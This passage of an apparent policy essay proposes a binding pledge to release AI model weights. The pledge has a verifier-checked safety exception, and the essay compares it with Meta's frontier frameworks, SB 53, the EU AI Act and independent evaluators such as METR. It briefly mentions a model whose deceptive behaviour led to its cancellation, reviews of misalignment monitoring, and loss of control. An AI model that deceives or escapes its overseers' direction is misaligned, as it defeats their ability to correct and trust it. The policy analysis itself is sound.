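The deposit helps even when the developer bears none of the harm from a dangerous release, a case that a flat charge could not solve. Suppose again that staying closed is worth 6 units to the developer, and that the verifier misses one real hazard in ten and wrongly confirms two imaginary ones in ten. With a safe model, the developer has a 0.2 chance of gaining 6 and a 0.8 chance of losing the deposit, so it expects to lose by asking if the deposit is above 1.5. With a hazardous model, it has a 0.9 chance of gaining 6 and a 0.1 chance of losing the deposit, so it expects to gain by asking if the deposit is below 54. Any deposit between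 those figures keeps safe models out of the review and raises the expected value to the public from 6.3 to 8.1. The wide range matters because outsiders can only guess what staying closed is worth to the developer.

Finally, the promise should bind anyone who buys the model, as Tesla's pledge binds buyers of its patents and National Semiconductor's offer did not. It should also still apply if the model is renamed. Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, and a less scrupulous company could argue that a renamed model was not the one it had promised.

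### A model clause

The following version uses invented dates and periods. The annex would list the tests, the margin over open models and the amount of the deposit.

> We will publish the weights of Model X, whatever we then call it, under the Apache 2.0 licence by June 30, 2027. We may withhold them only if the verifier named in the annex confirms that (1) after testers have fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they can, it gives substantial help towards an attack that could kill many people or shut down essential services, and (2) it gives clearly more help than any model the public can already download. If we ask for a review, we will announce it that day and give the verifier the model and a deposit. The verifier has 30 days and may take 30 more. If it does not confirm the hazard, we lose the deposit and publish the weights within a week. If it confirms the hazard, it will publish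 its findings, leaving out only what would help an attacker. We will release the most capable version that avoids the hazard, give vetted users access to the full model on terms that suit their work, and repay what people reasonably spent in reliance on this promise before our announcement. Permission to withhold ends after 90 days, or sooner if a comparable model becomes public. The verifier may renew it after new tests if more time would still help people protect themselves. If a law or court order forbids publication, we will publish when it no longer does. We will not change these terms for Model X, though the verifier may replace a test that no longer works. We will transfer the model only to someone who publicly accepts these terms. No disclaimer elsewhere limits this promise.

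The clause's last sentence addresses the English judgment on Moderna's boilerplate. The developer can avoid much of the argument about whether a statement on a website can bind anyone by also signing the clause as a contract with the verifier, expressly for the benefit of the model's future users.

### Meta's rules in 2025 and 2026

Meta's rules are the closest comparison, because Meta has published weights for years and has stated when it would withhold them. It issued the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). It replaced this with version 2 on April 7, 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Both versions start from "threat scenarios", which describe how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe.

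| | February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk means | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario but does not make it possible | Deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Response to high risk | "Do not release"; reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations", once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
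| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| An outcome is "net new" if | People could not bring it about with existing tools and resources | People could not bring it about with existing tools and resources, not counting general-purpose AI |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him |
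| Plans for open release | "We intend to continue to openly release models" | No such sentence |

The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it looks, because in 2025 Meta already planned to reduce high risks to moderate and could release moderate-risk models. The new wording mainly changes the starting point from keeping a model closed unless safeguards lower its risk to deploying it with safeguards that make the risk acceptable.

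That difference matters most for open weights. In version 2, Meta commits to testing safeguards on open models against attackers who can train the model further. Nobody has safeguards that reliably survive such training, so version 2, read strictly, would still keep the weights of any high-risk model private.

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 six months after rating the original model high for chemical and biological risk. Meta may have found version 1.2 less dangerous, judged that extra safety training would hold, or changed its thresholds. In the October announcement, Meta said only that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

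Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement of version 2, called the new rules "more rigorous", and in some respects they are. *Beyond the Binary* had criticized the 2025 rules for not committing Meta to publish anything, and Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against them. Version 2 promises a report with each major release and names the officers responsible. It also covers loss of control, meaning that people lose the ability to direct or shut down an AI system.

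As a safety exception, though, version 2 would give people waiting for weights less protection. Meta uses the "net new" test to decide which catastrophes its rules cover. Under the 2025 wording, it could drop an outcome from its rules once people could achieve it with existing tools, which presumably included open models. Under version 2, Meta compares the outcome with what would be possible without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's open model would not be a reason to drop it.

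The new baseline usefully stops each developer from excusing its model by pointing to the last one released. But it also means that a hazard may never stop counting as one, however many similar models people can download. Meta still plans to publish test results for comparable models, so readers can make the comparison themselves.

Another obstacle is a note beside the instruction to deploy models of moderate or lower risk. It says that final decisions "may also consider additional factors beyond those covered in this Framework". Meta breaks no promise by reserving this freedom, because the framework is not a pledge to release anything. But if Meta pledged to release models "subject to our framework", the note would let it withhold a safe model for commercial reasons.

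### The directors and the October framework

Under version 2, Meta's officers decide whether a model is too dangerous, and one of them, the Chief AI Officer, is also in charge of building it. In the August 2026 letter that promised new open models, Zuckerberg said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker", and suggested that the whole industry adopt a similar process.

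This improves on approval by officers alone, but the letter gave the directors a say over releases and did not mention decisions to withhold a model. A company that kept a harmless model private for profit would not have to submit that decision to them. The directors are also less independent than an outside verifier would be. They owe their duties to Meta and its shareholders, and Zuckerberg, who calls Meta "founder-controlled", holds most of the votes that elect them.

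When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it cited the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently the third name for its rules in under two years. The announcement links to a separate post about the framework but does not give the thresholds or mention the directors, so readers cannot tell from it whether Meta applied the April thresholds or whether the directors approved the release. A pledge that refers to a company's safety rules should therefore identify the version by date and attach its text.

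### Tiers and outside assessors

When one company writes a withholding clause for one model, other companies may still use different thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored better on general benchmarks. The paper proposes that government safety institutes set common thresholds and test methods. Most models would stay open, and those above the thresholds would go to vetted researchers.

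MAIAM goes further and has regulators or a standards body sort models into three tiers. They would place each model in the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its purpose and safety record. The public could not download the weights of top-tier models.

Common thresholds would make a safety exception easier to write and harder to manipulate. But neither scheme has rules that depend on whether the developer has promised to publish, and one of MAIAM's rules would work badly for a developer that has. If a developer has not shown that its model is safe, MAIAM may provisionally put the model in the next tier up. Tests cannot prove safety, so a developer could escape its promise by testing too little. A developer that has promised to release a model should have to prove the hazard in order to withhold it.

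Both schemes need evaluators with deep access to models, and two companies have begun to provide it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

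These groups could probably do the verifier's technical work, and METR has been willing to criticise its host. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed that the risk was low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". So far, though, these groups have been asked to catch companies that understate a danger. A verifier for a safety exception also has to catch companies that exaggerate one, and people who have spent their careers worrying about AI may be too ready to confirm a hazard.

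Adding members who favour open release would help. So would publishing dissenters' reasons, as the H5N1 board did. The developer would also have to give up its power to delay publication, because the clause depends on deadlines.

### What the law can enforce

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

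SB 53 does not require anyone to release weights, but it could support a safety exception to a release pledge. If the developer put the exception's tests and the verifier's role into its published framework, ignoring them would violate the law. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. On its face, that covers inventing a hazard as well as concealing one, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The penalty is small compared with the profits from a leading model, and people who relied on the pledge cannot sue under the law.

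The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover models that carry "systemic risk". The law presumes that risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, so a frontier developer cannot avoid these duties by publishing its weights.

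The duties have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, including by restricting a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). European regulators can therefore stop a release but cannot require one, so the model clause deals with legal bans separately. A ban excuses the developer while it lasts, and the promise applies again afterwards.

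### Hard cases

If the verifier confirms a hazard in April and a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in June, withholding no longer protects anyone, so the developer should publish without waiting for the 90 days to end. The developer has little reason to point this out, so anyone should be able to ask the verifier to repeat the comparison. The verifier should use the tests in the annex, because two models with the same general score can differ greatly in biology or hacking.

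The case is harder if the rival has an equal model but is keeping it private. Each company can truthfully say that it would add danger by publishing first, so both could wait indefinitely. The clause therefore lets the verifier renew the permission to withhold only if more time would still help people protect themselves. If defenders have finished their repairs, or have stopped making any, the wait should end.

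Evidence of a hazard can itself be dangerous, since a detailed account of how a model helped make a toxin might help someone repeat it. The verifier can see all the evidence and publish the scores, the comparison with open models and its conclusion. The verifier, rather than the company, should decide what to leave out, because companies have other reasons for secrecy. Under version 2, Meta may redact its reports to protect trade secrets, and SB 53 allows this too.

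Readers still have to trust the verifier about the evidence they cannot see, but the verifier can tell them whether that evidence strengthens or weakens the developer's case. METR did this in its review of Anthropic, reporting that examples missing from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker.

If someone discovers the hazard only after the weights are out, the exception is useless for that model, and the developer can do little beyond warning defenders. Because people can already use the dangerous model, the next model the developer has promised adds less risk, and the developer may have to release it if it is no more dangerous. That is uncomfortable, but withholding it would not take the earlier model away from anyone. If the next model is more dangerous, the discovery is good evidence that the extra danger is real.

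The developer may also rewrite the threshold after making the promise. The log of main changes in Meta's version 2 omits the change to a "net new" baseline and the removal of the sentence about open release. A reader could find both only by comparing the two versions.

The model clause avoids this problem by fixing the terms for each model, as the NIH did for existing grants in 2014. But a fixed threshold can prove too lax. The developer may then ask the verifier to agree to a stricter one, but it should have to show evidence that it did not have when it made the promise.

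### Too rigid, or too easy to game

Some people will object that nobody can list every danger in advance. Meta's 2025 rules covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A clause written then would not have covered the deceptive behaviour that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

The objection is right about the list, but the developer can add a narrow exception. The verifier could confirm a hazard that is not in the annex but is as severe as those that are, which would let the developer withhold release for a single period of 60 days. That permission would lapse unless the developer and the verifier wrote a test for the hazard in that time. This leaves some judgement to the verifier, who does not profit from the decision.

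The opposite objection is that a company will get round the clause. It could make its model look uniquely dangerous by spending months drawing out the model's most dangerous abilities while testing the open models carelessly. The verifier should therefore give every model in the comparison the same fine-tuning, tools and number of attempts. A company could also leave hazardous material in the training data so that the model fails the hazard test. The duty to release the most capable safe version discourages this but does not prevent it, because a model retrained or filtered late may be a poor substitute.

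The easiest way to evade the clause is to promise nothing. Some developers that find a verifier, a deposit and a deadline too burdensome will probably go back to writing that they "hope" to share their models. But a developer that wants other firms to build on an unfinished model has to give them some assurance, and a pledge with a safety exception is less risky for the developer than an unconditional one. Funders and large customers can also ask for the clause in return for their money, as the genome funders asked for prompt release.
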